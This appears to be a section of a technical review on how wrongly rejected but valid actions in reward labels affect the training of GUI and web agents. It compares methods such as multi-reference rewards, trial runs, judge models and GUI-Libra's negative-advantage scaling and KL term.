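Researchers have tried to judge alternative actions more fairly by using capable models, people and trial runs. Agents and reward models usually do better with the corrected labels, but most experiments changed other things at the same time. In the experiment that came closest to isolating the effect of the labels, an agent using desktop software finished almost twice as many tasks when its reward accepted any of several verified actions. All of these methods still leave false negatives, and they tend to miss good actions that few people or models would choose.

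### A teacher model with five chances to agree

*From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the demonstrations behind the WebPRM Collection but replaced the rejected actions. Its method, SURFPRM, joins the recordings from each of 50 websites into a graph whose nodes are page elements such as buttons and links. Some edges connect an element to another that contains it, and others connect two elements that a demonstrator used in succession. Six rules then pick a different element on the current page as the target of the rejected action. The last column below gives hypothetical good actions that each rule could reject.

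| Why the rule picks this element | Pairs | A good action it could reject |
|---|---|---|
| Its text resembles the right element's, but it is far away in the graph | 5,022 | A second link to the same page |
| It is further from the last element used in the task | 4,020 | A slower route, or one that no demonstrator took |
| The demonstrator used it later in the task | 304 | Filling in a form in a different order |
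| It is close to the right element in the page structure | 223 | A link inside the same product box |
| The demonstrator has already used it | 166 | Reopening a menu that has closed |
| It leads back to a recently used element | 86 | Going back to compare another camera |

When Peng and colleagues apply the rule about similar text, they skip any element within four steps of the demonstrated one in the graph, because such elements often belong to a valid route. The other five rules have no such exemption.

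The graph is also very sparse, with only 8,271 edges among 116,182 elements. Each edge touches two elements, so at least 86% of the elements have no edge and count as unreachable. A "Cameras" menu that no demonstrator opened would probably be one of them. The safeguard would not protect it, and the rule about the last element would treat it as infinitely far from the goal.

Peng and colleagues then had a teacher model, GPT-5.6-sol, compare the two actions in each of 10,000 pairs without showing it which one came from the demonstration. They kept a pair if the teacher chose the demonstrated action. Otherwise they repeated the comparison, and they dropped the pair only if all five answers contradicted the label. The teacher's answer matched the label on the first attempt for 9,528 pairs and on a later attempt for 293, so they dropped the remaining 179. The process cost about $335.

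If the teacher prefers the rejected action with probability $p$, independently on each attempt, the filter drops the pair with probability $p^5$. If the teacher chose at random between two equally good actions, the filter would drop only 1 in 32 such pairs. Even if the teacher preferred the rejected action four times out of five, the filter would keep about two thirds of them. A pair that passes the filter may therefore still contain two equally good actions.

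The teacher's answers suggest that random choices between equally good actions were not the main problem. If the teacher had chosen at random on every such pair, one in eight of those pairs would have passed on the third attempt. Only 67 pairs did, so it probably chose at random on no more than about 540 of the 10,000 pairs. Yet when Peng and colleagues checked 100 of the surviving pairs by hand, 12 of the rejected actions were acceptable, which implies about 1,180 such actions in the whole dataset.

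On many of these, the teacher must have consistently preferred the demonstration. The prompt asked which response was better, and a slower action can lose that comparison every time even though it works. If the estimate of 1,180 is right, the filter caught at most 13% of the false negatives, a figure that assumes all 179 dropped pairs were false negatives.

In the same audit, Peng and colleagues checked 100 pairs from the training data for WebArbiter, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built on the WebPRM Collection, and found that 30 of the rejected actions were acceptable. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from 22% to 40%, well above the one in ten to one in six that the AndroidControl corrections suggested. Peng and colleagues don't explain how the checkers treated slower routes, or whether they knew which dataset a pair came from.

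The teacher dropped too few pairs to explain the fall from 30% to 12%, since the rate would have been at most 13.6% without the filter. Most of the improvement must come from the new way of proposing rejected actions. The new method uses the graph to pick plausible decoys, whereas the WebPRM Collection sampled them from models that could find a second route.

Peng and colleagues trained reward models on both sets of pairs and tested them on WebPRMBench, leaving out the Mind2Web part because its websites overlap with the training data. The table shows the number of steps, out of the remaining 443, on which a judge preferred the demonstrated action to all four rejected ones. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

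| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 148 | 278 |
| WebArbiter's pairs | 198 | 270 |
| New pairs, built without the graph | 206 | Not tested |
| New pairs, built with the graph | 217 | 293 |

The published averages make the graph look more effective because they weight the benchmark's three parts equally, although one part has only 30 steps. By that measure, the graph adds 9.3 points to the 3B model's score, compared with 2.5 points when every step counts equally. The 9B model did slightly worse, by eight steps, after training on WebArbiter's pairs than with no training. Wrong labels may harm a stronger model more, but a difference this small could also be chance.

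The new pairs also helped agents finish more tasks. Peng and colleagues used the 9B reward models to choose among five proposed actions at each step on WebArena-lite. When GPT-4o proposed the actions, their percentages correspond to about 78 completed tasks out of 171 with the new pairs and 64 with WebArbiter's. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 61 and 57. On GitLab, GPT-4o had a lower success rate with either reward model than on its own, as it did with Web-Shepherd. All three reward models learned from the same demonstrations, but Peng and colleagues think the rate fell because GitLab looks unlike the consumer websites in the training data.

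These gains can't be credited to fewer false negatives alone. In the new data, 75% of pairs compare two actions of the same type on elements that exist on the page, up from 24% in WebArbiter's. This removes some of the shortcuts a model could use instead of judgement. Peng and colleagues also removed each action's written reasons and had the teacher write new explanations. The version without the graph used the same teacher filter and had nearly the same share of closely matched pairs, yet it beat WebArbiter's pairs by only eight steps. Peng and colleagues didn't train a version without the filter.

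### Several right answers for one step

To create a folder in a file manager, an agent can use the right-click menu, a toolbar icon or a keyboard shortcut. An ordinary matching reward recognises only one of these. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, instead compare the agent's action with every action that annotators have approved, and keep the best score:

$$R(s,a) = \max_{a^* \in \mathcal{A}^*(s)} \phi(a, a^*).$$

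Here $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ is the set of approved actions and $\phi$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. When the reference is a click, an action gets 10 of the 15 points for being the right type and the other 5 for being in the right position. If that click is the only reference, a click in completely the wrong place scores about 0.67, while a keyboard shortcut that works scores 0. Adding the shortcut to the approved set raises its score to 1.

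To find the approved actions, Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B propose five actions for each state, sampled at a high temperature. Human annotators then marked each distinct proposal right or wrong. They covered 11,000 states in about 120 hours, or about 39 seconds per state.

Wu and colleagues tested the reward on a 2-billion-parameter agent first trained by distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and learns to match a larger model's probabilities. They then trained it further with GRPO, using either one reference or several. Some versions also earned a reward for a sensible written plan. The table gives average success rates over five runs on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and on Lite-Bench, their own set of 160 tasks.

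| Training after distillation | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 55.9% |
| One reference | 6.6% | 52.9% |
| Several references | 11.8% | 60.6% |
| One reference, plus plan reward | 8.1% | 59.2% |
| Several references, plus plan reward | 13.2% | 63.1% |

The one-reference reward made the agent worse on both benchmarks. With several references, the agent held steady on OSWorld and improved on Lite-Bench. The two rewards led to OSWorld scores 5.3 points apart, or about 19 of 361 tasks. The decline with one reference looks like the one Ant Group saw under a matching reward, and here it went away once more actions counted as right.

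A third benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, helps rule out a general benefit from extra annotation. Its tasks require a model to find one element on the screen, so there is usually only one right place to click. The number of references hardly mattered (42.4% with one and 42.7% with several).

The comparison may be flawed because the recorded runs came from an AI system and contained some mistakes. If the one-reference version trained on unchecked recorded actions, part of the gain came from fixing wrong references.

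Wu and colleagues also measured variety, which few of these studies do. They sampled eight actions from the agent in each of 50 states with several approved actions. After training with several references and the plan reward, the share of valid actions rose from 57% to 64%, while the number of different valid actions per state stayed at 0.66. By this measure, the agent became more reliable without narrowing its range of actions. They don't report this count for the agent trained with one reference, so the study links false negatives to failed tasks but not directly to lost variety.

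The number of references mattered less during distillation. The small agent reached 11.0% on OSWorld when the larger model received one randomly chosen approved action as a hint, and 11.6% when the larger model received the approved action closest to the agent's own attempt. A hint changes the larger model's probabilities but does not reduce the probability of every other action to zero.

The proposals can still miss rare actions. If Qwen3-VL-32B chooses a workable menu 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that none of its five proposals includes it. In that case, the annotators never see the menu, and the reward still counts it as wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their approved sets are incomplete.

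### Trying the alternatives out

Before labeling each candidate action, Guo and colleagues return the environment to the same state, execute the action, and continue for a few steps if its effect is still unclear. A language model then uses the outcome to label the action as advancing the goal, worse, or uncertain. They discard the uncertain actions, so these count neither for nor against the agent.

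They also give each state several goals. At a checkout page, "Place order" is right if the user wants to buy now but wrong if they want to change the order first. The agent has to rank the same actions differently for each goal, which discourages it from always doing what people usually do on that page.

Guo and colleagues trained a 3B agent on 1,482 decisions, which raised its score on unseen games in ALFWorld, a household simulator, from 60.4% to 91.8%. The agent had already been trained on about 11 times as many demonstration steps. When it only imitated the good actions in the same data, it reached 84.3%, so learning from the rejected actions added 7.5 points.

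The agent reached 91.8% when the rejected actions were the ones the policy was most likely to take, 74.6% when they were random, and 67.2% when they were the least likely. Using likely actions as negatives (hard negatives) is risky when labels are unreliable, but the labels here had been checked with trial runs, which may be why hard negatives worked so well.

Guo and colleagues did not train a model on the same candidates labelled by comparison with a demonstration, or test the effect of keeping the uncertain actions as negatives. Their results show that a well-checked dataset can be very useful, but not how much of its value comes from the checking.

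Trial runs can themselves create false negatives if developers label every step by how the run ended. *TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to find the cheapest Coca-Cola. It correctly clicks the button that sorts by price, then makes a mistake later. The click is labelled as wrong because the run failed, while the same click in a successful run is labelled as right. The paper reports such conflicts at a rate of 38.7% in runs on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, and 27.0% on the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

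Their repair merges matching states from different runs into a tree. Two states match if they share a web address and either look identical or were reached by the same actions since the address last changed. Developers can then see whether an action led to success in any run that included it.

To test the labels, Chen and colleagues used KTO, which trains a model on single actions marked good or bad. A 14B model completed 26.8% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks before training and 27.1% after training on the conflicting labels. With labels from the tree, it completed 34.4%. The same change raised a larger model's success on Taobao from 72.9% to 77.6%, or by about two tasks out of 50. Each comparison uses the same training method, but the tree also identifies redundant steps, so the two sets of labels may differ in more than the conflicts.

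Chen and colleagues' full method uses the tree to build preference pairs, in which a slower route loses to a faster one. The largest part of its reward is the length of the shortest possible route divided by the length of the best known route through the action. If the shortest possible route takes four steps, an action whose best known route takes six scores 0.67 on this part.

The method then weights each pair by the difference in reward divided by the standard deviation of the rewards in that state. When a state has only two actions, this ratio is the same however small the difference, so a detour of one extra step gets as much weight as a mistake that ruins the task.

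*MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) estimates an action's value from many continuations. Several language models take turns on a maths or reasoning question, while a tree search explores different messages at each turn. Each finished attempt scores +1 or −1, and a message's value is the average score of the attempts that passed through it. Two messages at the same point form a preference pair if their values differ at all.

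Two equally good actions will often look different under this rule. Suppose each leads to success 80% of the time and the search tries each of them four times. Their average success rates will differ in 64% of cases, and more attempts would make a tie less likely. This noise favours each action equally often, so it tends to cancel over many pairs, unlike a demonstrator's habit.

Short or clumsy continuations can add a bias that doesn't cancel out. If an agent opens the right menu but then often gets lost in the submenus, it may finish the task only 20% of the time. Four attempts would then all fail in 41% of cases, and opening the menu would look useless.

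With 7B models, the search scored 4.1 to 14.5 points higher on four sets of questions when guided by Yazdani and colleagues' reward model than when guided by one that scored only finished answers. This shows the value of scoring each step, but it doesn't measure the harm from false negatives, because neither reward model learned from a comparison with a demonstration.

Text puzzles and household simulators also let developers test actions without real consequences, whereas testing "Place order" on a live shop means placing an order. Peng and colleagues avoid trial runs partly because some actions are irreversible and live pages are hard to copy or reset. Developers can use working copies of websites, as WebArena does, but a copy may lack the real site's stock levels, logins and payment checks. If developers execute only actions they can undo, payments and deletions keep their old labels,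 even though mistakes in those steps harm users most.

### Judging an action without a reference

A judge model can score an action that nobody has executed. In *PRO-CUA*, the judge receives the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed target marked. It gives a 1 if the action would help complete the task and a 0 if not. Because the judge doesn't need a demonstrated action, developers can also train on states from failed runs, which offer no trustworthy reference action.

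One experiment kept the training states the same and changed only the source of the reward. All the states came from successful runs, which should favour the matching rule. The success rates are for WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

| Source of the reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.5% |
| Comparison with a reference action | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 36.8% |

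The judges add about two points, much less than Wu and colleagues gained on OSWorld by accepting more references. One reason may be that the reference actions came from the agent's own successful runs. Rewarding the agent for matching them would mostly reinforce what it already did, whereas rewarding it for matching someone else's recordings could push it away from routes that worked. The judges can also correct false positives, so this small gain may not come entirely from accepting good alternatives.

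GPT-5-mini approved about half of the actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, yet the agents ended up almost equally successful. GRPO compares actions within a group, which reduces the effect of a judge's overall leniency or strictness, but leniency still changes the size of the advantages. If a judge approves half of a group, each rejected action has an advantage of −1. If it approves 70%, the advantage is −1.53. A lenient judge should therefore wrongly reject fewer good actions, but training penalizes each of those more heavily.

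A judge may also have narrow preferences. GPT-5.6-sol preferred the demonstrated action at the first attempt on 95% of Peng and colleagues' pairs, although about 12% of the rejected actions that passed the filter would have worked. Some of those preferences were surely reasonable, since one route may be quicker than another. But a bias in the judge could do more harm than the same bias in a single demonstrator, because a judge biased against menus can reject them on every website, while a person who never opens menus affects only their own recordings.

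The experiments in *PRO-CUA* can't rule this out. Both the smaller judge and the agents are Qwen3-VL models, so the judge may favour actions it would have chosen itself. A judge from another company led to nearly the same success rate, which is reassuring, but success rate doesn't measure how many routes to the goal the agent knows.

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using votes from several different models to reduce the bias of a single judge. To decide whether the agent has succeeded, the models check for specific visual evidence instead of judging the final screen as a whole. Ant Group applies such checks to whole runs and to individual steps.

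Voting works best when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each independently reject a good action 20% of the time, the majority will reject it about 10% of the time. If all three reject the same good actions, voting doesn't help. Language models learn from much of the same text, so some of their mistakes probably overlap.

Developers can measure a judge's errors by comparing its judgments with people's. Wu and colleagues did this for the model that scores their agent's written plans. It recognised 95% of the cases that people rated as good, but 19% of the cases it approved were not good, so it tended to be lenient. These overall figures could still hide a tendency to reject unusual actions that work, because unusual actions make up only a small part of a typical sample. Developers would need to test the judge on working actions that people rarely choose to detect this.

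### What each comparison changes

| Comparison | What may change besides the labels of good alternatives |
|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: several references or one | The quality of the reference action |
| Chen and colleagues: KTO with labels from the tree or from whole runs | The labels of redundant steps |
| *PRO-CUA*: judge or matching rule | The labels of bad actions, and partial credit |
| Peng and colleagues: new pairs or WebArbiter's | The rejected actions themselves, the written reasons and the teacher's explanations |
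| Guo and colleagues: ranking or imitation | The loss; the labels stay the same |
| Yazdani and colleagues: step scores or outcome scores | What the reward model scores |

Wu and colleagues' comparison is the most informative about false negatives, because it mainly changes which good actions earn a reward. Chen and colleagues' test with KTO is nearly as informative, but its false negatives are good actions in failed runs rather than good actions that differ from a demonstration. The other comparisons are better evidence of whether a whole method works than of which part of it helped.

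Training one reward model on the WebPRM Collection's original labels and another on corrected ones looks feasible. People working at the pace of Wu and colleagues' annotators could check the rejected actions at all 9,473 steps in roughly 100 hours, although long web pages might take more time.

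## Experiments that weaken the penalty for differing from the demonstration

Developers can also leave the faulty labels in place and penalize the agent less for departing from the demonstration. The main test of this idea is GUI-Libra, Yang and colleagues' method for training agents that use phones and websites. Their agents improved a lot, but most of the gain came from other parts of the training. A term that keeps the agent close to its earlier behaviour probably helped a little. The evidence for the lighter penalty is weak, and a short calculation suggests that on average it changes how fast the agent learns from a state without changing what it learns there.

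### What a match shows and a mismatch doesn't

GUI-Libra first trains a model on demonstrations with written reasoning, then uses GRPO on about 40,000 recorded steps, rewarding actions that match the demonstration. Yang and colleagues call this reward partially verifiable because a match shows that an action is acceptable, but an action that doesn't match may be acceptable too. Even a match is reliable only if the demonstrated action is right, and the errors they found in AndroidControl put that in doubt.

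The version they used in training is a little less strict. An action earns a tenth of the reward for being well formed. It earns the rest if it has the right type, lands inside the target element and contains text that shares enough words with the demonstrated text. In the camera shop, "Sony digital camera" would therefore be accepted in place of "Sony camera", but opening the "Cameras" menu would still earn only a tenth of the reward.

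Let $M$ now be the match rate, the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action, averaged over the recorded states. Let $v$ be the off-demonstration valid mass, averaged over the same states. A benchmark that compares actions with recordings measures $M$ but not $v$.

### A bound on task success

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent's chance $J$ of finishing a task is at least

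$$J \ge 1 - H \times C \times (1 - M - v),$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of steps. The last factor, $1 - M - v$, is the chance of an unacceptable action in a recorded state. $C$ adjusts for the fact that the agent may reach other states than the demonstrator did. It is the largest factor by which the agent visits any state, at any step, more often than the recordings contain it. Adding the chances of a bad action over $H$ steps gives an upper limit on the chance of making at least one, and the proof assumes that a run with no bad actions succeeds.

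Here are two hypothetical policies with $H = 10$ and $C = 1$:

| | Match rate $M$ | Valid mass $v$ | Chance of a bad action per step | Guaranteed success | Success if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 50% | 60% |
| Second policy | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0% | 35% |

The second policy would score 15 points higher on a matching benchmark, but it makes twice as many mistakes, and the bound gives no guarantee for it. The last column shows that the bound is pessimistic but ranks the two policies correctly.

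The guarantee depends on several strong assumptions, including that every failed run contains an unacceptable action. An agent can run out of steps by repeatedly opening a page and pressing "back", without ever doing anything irreversible. For this assumption to hold, "acceptable" must therefore mean that an action makes progress, which is stricter than leaving the task possible.

The agent must also stay within the recorded states, but a live website stops matching them as soon as a price or banner changes.

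Setting $C$ to 1 is also optimistic. Suppose every recording has ten steps and no screen appears at two different steps. First screens then make up a tenth of the recorded states, but the agent is always on a first screen at step one, so $C = 10$ even for an agent that copies the demonstrator perfectly. With $C = 10$, the bound guarantees nothing unless the chance of a bad action is below 1%. The proof also works if $C$ compares the recordings with the agent's visits averaged over all steps, in which case $C$ is 1 for a perfect copy.

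### How group-relative training sets the penalty

Let $p$ be the share of a GRPO group that matches the demonstration. The mean reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages of a match and a mismatch are

$$A_+ = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_- = \frac{0-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Yang and colleagues sample eight actions per state, which gives these values:

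| Matches out of eight | Each match | Each mismatch | All mismatches together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The penalty for a single mismatch grows as the policy chooses the demonstrated action more often. If seven samples type into the search box and one opens the "Cameras" menu, the menu click gets an advantage of −2.65, seven times the penalty it would get if only one sample had typed. If all eight open the menu, the rewards are equal and the policy doesn't change, so a policy that has settled on its own route avoids this penalty. A policy that mostly follows the demonstrator loses its remaining alternatives.

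Part of this growth comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) also analyses Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean. Under Dr. GRPO, a mismatch gets an advantage of $-p$, so the menu click among seven matches would get −0.88.

*UI-MOPD* (2026), another method for training agents on several platforms, also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The reward is 1 for a full match, −0.5 for any other valid action and −1 for an invalid one. If every action in the group is valid, a mismatch gets an advantage of $-1.5p$, where $p$ is the fraction of actions that match. This depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so making the mismatch reward negative doesn't itself increase the penalty, and a group of valid actions with no matches still produces no update. An action that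 is right except for one detail gets the same −0.5 as a valid action that is completely different.

### Scaling down the negative updates

GUI-Libra multiplies every negative advantage by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + k\,p,\; 1)$$

and leaves the positive ones alone. Yang and colleagues usually choose a positive $k$, so that the discount is largest when few samples match. They reason that once the policy concentrates on the demonstrated action, the remaining mismatches are more likely to be real mistakes.

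This reasoning doesn't hold within a single state, where the share of mismatches that are acceptable depends on how the policy divides probability among the actions that differ from the demonstration. If the demonstrated action is typing, and the policy types 40% of the time, opens the menu 40% and clicks an irrelevant link 20%, two thirds of its mismatches are acceptable. If typing rises to 90% and the other two shrink in proportion, the share is still two thirds.

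The reasoning could hold across states. A payment page may offer only one way to continue, so most samples match and the others are wrong, while a home page may offer four ways to begin, so few samples match and most of the others are fine. But few samples will also match on a difficult page where the agent usually errs, and the rule reduces the penalty for those mistakes just as much. The AndroidControl audit also raises doubt, because the stronger agent's mismatches became successes more often than the weaker agents' did. Yang and colleagues don't report how often mismatches are acceptable at different values of $p$. This would be easy to check on the 11,000 states for which Wu and colleagues collected several approved actions.

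The settings also differ between models and leave most groups unchanged. The last column of this table follows from the published settings and groups of eight.

| Model | $\lambda_0$ | $k$ | Groups in which the penalty changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.9 | 0.5 | One match: multiplied by 0.96 |
| 4B | 0.5 | 1.5 | One match: 0.69; two matches: 0.88 |
| 7B | 1.4 | −0.5 | Seven matches: 0.96 |
| 8B | 0.5 | 2.0 | One match: 0.75 |

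For the 7B model, $k$ is negative, so the discount applies where, by the stated reasoning, it should be smallest. For the other three models, it applies where the penalty is already mild. The 4B model's mildest penalty shrinks from −0.38 to −0.26, while a lone menu click among seven matches still gets the full −2.65.

A calculation that isn't in the paper suggests that the rule has little effect on average. Let $g_+$ be the average parameter change that makes a sampled match more likely, and $g_-$ the same for a sampled mismatch. Because probabilities sum to one, $p\,g_+ + (1-p)\,g_- = 0$ when the group's share of matches equals the policy's own. The average update in a state is then

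$$p\,A_+\,g_+ + \lambda\,(1-p)\,A_-\,g_- = p\,(A_+ - \lambda A_-)\,g_+ .$$

The update points in the same direction whatever the value of $\lambda$, because making everything else less likely has, on average, the same effect as making the demonstrated action more likely. The discount only scales the update's size by $1-(1-\lambda)p$, which for the 4B model is 0.96 when one sample in eight matches and 0.97 when two in eight do.

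The calculation covers the first update after sampling and leaves out other terms in the loss. Individual updates still vary, so a discount can protect a good action that happened to be sampled often in one group. But for the agent to learn that the menu is better than the irrelevant link, the reward has to score them differently, as it does when Wu and colleagues accept any of several approved actions.

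### What the scaling experiments found

Yang and colleagues trained the 4B model with and without the scaling. The agent completed 49 of 115 AndroidWorld tasks with it and 45 without it. On WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 web tasks, scaling raised the average success rate over four runs from 22.2% to 24.4%. On AndroidControl-v2, their cleaned version of the phone benchmark, the share of matching steps rose from 59.8% to 62.3% when the agent received only the overall goal. It fell from 87.7% to 86.4% when the agent also received step instructions.

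The 3B model's results show how much such scores can vary for other reasons. Its main results appear to include the scaling, and a separate comparison appears to leave it out, but the two versions should be almost identical with the settings used for this model. Both completed 29 AndroidWorld tasks, but they matched the demonstration on 85.9% and 89.5% of AndroidControl-v2 steps with step instructions, a wider gap than any between the two 4B versions. Four extra AndroidWorld tasks could easily be chance.

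In another test, Yang and colleagues applied the same discount in every state. The 3B agent completed 23 AndroidWorld tasks when negative updates were multiplied by 0.9, and 22 when they were multiplied by 0.75. They report 29 for the adaptive rule, but its listed scores match those of the model that seems to have had no scaling on every benchmark. The test is therefore better evidence that a constant discount did worse than no discount. They left the adaptive rule out of their other ablations because, as they acknowledge, it is sensitive to its settings.

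### Staying close to a reference policy

GUI-Libra's other safeguard is a KL term, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen reference policy, the model as it stood after learning from demonstrations. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Many recent methods for training on mathematics drop this term, but Yang and colleagues argue that agents need it because their rewards are ambiguous and their mistakes lead to unfamiliar states.

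They tested several strengths on the 3B model. Pass@1 is the share of recorded steps on which a single attempt matches the demonstrated action, and Pass@4 is the share on which at least one of four attempts does. Both columns show results on AndroidControl-v2 when the agent is given only the overall goal.

| Weight of the KL term | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Gap in points | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
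| Before reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 64.6% | 20.1 | 15 |
| 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 8.2 | 25 |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 10.0 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 13.3 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 16.3 | 23 |

With the matching reward, the model completed ten more AndroidWorld tasks even without the KL term. Adding the KL term at its best weight gained four more, and a weight ten times larger removed that gain. As with the scaling, differences this small may be partly chance, although the KL term also added four tasks when the model had gone through a more ordinary first stage.

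Without the KL term, reinforcement learning improved the agent's single attempts but lowered its Pass@4, the chance of matching the demonstrator at least once in four tries. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, also fell sharply. The training reward rose almost exactly as it did with the KL term, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

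Ant Group's report of falling task success raised the question of whether step scores predict task completion. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between the two across saved versions of their 3B and 7B models. It was 0.89 with the KL term and 0.63 without it. The published p-values imply about 14 versions in each group. Versions saved during the same run are not independent, but even if they were, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

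They also trained models only to find a named element on the screen, a task with one step and one right place to click. Scores on two such benchmarks agreed closely, and slightly more closely without the KL term (0.98). This fits the idea that agents need the term because of difficulties specific to longer tasks. It can't show which difficulty matters, because the simpler task removes both the alternative actions and the build-up of mistakes.

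### A more predictable agent may be a narrower one

The theory behind the KL term contains a tension. Suppose the term keeps the divergence from the reference policy below $\varepsilon$ in every state, and the reference gives actions other than the demonstrated one an average probability of $\delta$. Yang and colleagues prove that

$$v \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

If the reference takes the demonstrated action 85% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the valid mass can't exceed 25%. This cap rules out the first policy in the earlier table, which has a valid mass of 35% and a guaranteed success of 50%, while the second policy, which has no guarantee, stays within it. So the KL term makes the match rate a better predictor of success partly by limiting good alternatives, which would raise the bound on success.

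By the same mathematics, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, the policy's total probability on valid actions can fall at most ten percentage points below the reference's. The KL term thus preserves whatever variety survived the first stage of training, but that stage taught the model to copy demonstrations. In the experiment, stronger KL terms went with a wider gap between Pass@1 and Pass@4, which suggests that in practice the term slows narrowing more than it causes it.

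Yang and colleagues also use the KL term to limit $C$, but that limit is too loose to be useful. It is the reference policy's value of $C$ plus $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rarest recorded state's share of the training steps. If all 40,000 training steps are distinct states, the added term is 80,000 for $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, although $C$ can never exceed 40,000.

The protection may also depend on stopping training early. GUI-Libra stops after 300 rounds. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' equation for GRPO with clean rewards, the odds of a rewarded answer can still grow by a factor of about $e^{40}$ with a KL weight of 0.05. A policy trained until the odds had grown that much would almost never take an action that isn't rewarded.

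### Reading Pass@1 and Pass@4

After training, all four GUI-Libra models matched the demonstration more often and finished more tasks. The 3B and 7B models started from Qwen2.5-VL, and the 4B and 8B models from Qwen3-VL. The Pass columns again show results on AndroidControl-v2 when the model is given only the overall goal.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Gap in points | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
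| 3B | 36.4% → 57.3% | 50.8% → 67.1% | 14.4 → 9.8 | 3.5% → 25.2% |
| 7B | 46.5% → 59.3% | 58.5% → 67.3% | 12.0 → 8.0 | 7.8% → 29.6% |
| 4B | 49.3% → 62.3% | 63.3% → 68.6% | 14.0 → 6.3 | 27.0% → 42.6% |
| 8B | 54.8% → 64.3% | 66.1% → 70.6% | 11.3 → 6.3 | 30.4% → 42.6% |

The 8B model's score also rose from 15.3% to 26.6% on WebArena-Lite-v2 and from 19.3% to 28.0% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. These tests accept any route to the goal, so the gains show that the training made the agents more useful. Each starting score is from the original model, so the gains reflect both training stages together.

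For the 8B model, the gap between Pass@1 and Pass@4 fell from 11.3 to 6.3 points. This means that further attempts now add fewer matches, and it's tempting to conclude that the agent has lost useful variety. But in any one state, Pass@4 depends only on the probability $q$ of matching the demonstrated action:

$$\text{Pass@4} = 1 - (1-q)^4.$$

The probability of opening the "Cameras" menu doesn't appear in this formula. Two agents that each type into the search box 64% of the time will have the same Pass@1 and the same Pass@4, even if one spends the remaining 36% opening the menu, which also makes progress, and the other spends it clicking the irrelevant link, which doesn't. The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@4 could therefore shrink because an agent makes fewer mistakes or because it tries fewer good alternatives.

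The remaining failures are just as hard to interpret. The trained 8B model missed the demonstrated action in all four attempts on 29.4% of steps. It may have failed to find a workable action on those steps, or it may have settled on a different one that works. To tell which, someone would have to execute the unmatched actions or compare them with a list of approved ones.

### Other ways to discount one-sided labels

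Most other work on faulty rejections concerns mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while false negatives that affect a particular kind of answer can stop progress on it. Models learn to avoid the kinds of answer that a checker rejects. In one experiment, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. An agent that stops using the menu because only typing earns a reward is doing something similar.

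El Mansouri and colleagues correct for the checker's known error rates. Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time and the checker rejects half of those correct answers at random. The average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers shrinks from 2.04 to 1.09, so the model learns more slowly and, in theory, also ends up less accurate. They undo this by rescaling the training signal after GRPO has standardised the rewards, because standardising would cancel an earlier rescaling. With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code.

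The correction assumes one false-negative rate for all the correct answers to a question, but when the only demonstration uses typing, the reward always accepts typing and always rejects the menu. Gupta and Joshi report the same weakness in a related correction that needs only the false-negative rate. That correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats, but it failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates.

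*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, separates the change in the total probability of wrong answers during this kind of training from the competition among correct ones. In an agent, typing displaces use of the menu through the second process. A correction that restores the average strength of the signal addresses the first process and need not change the second. More computing power may not solve the problem either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* finds that adding errors to a mathematics checker lowered the models' accuracy, and that sampling many more answers per question did not close the gap.

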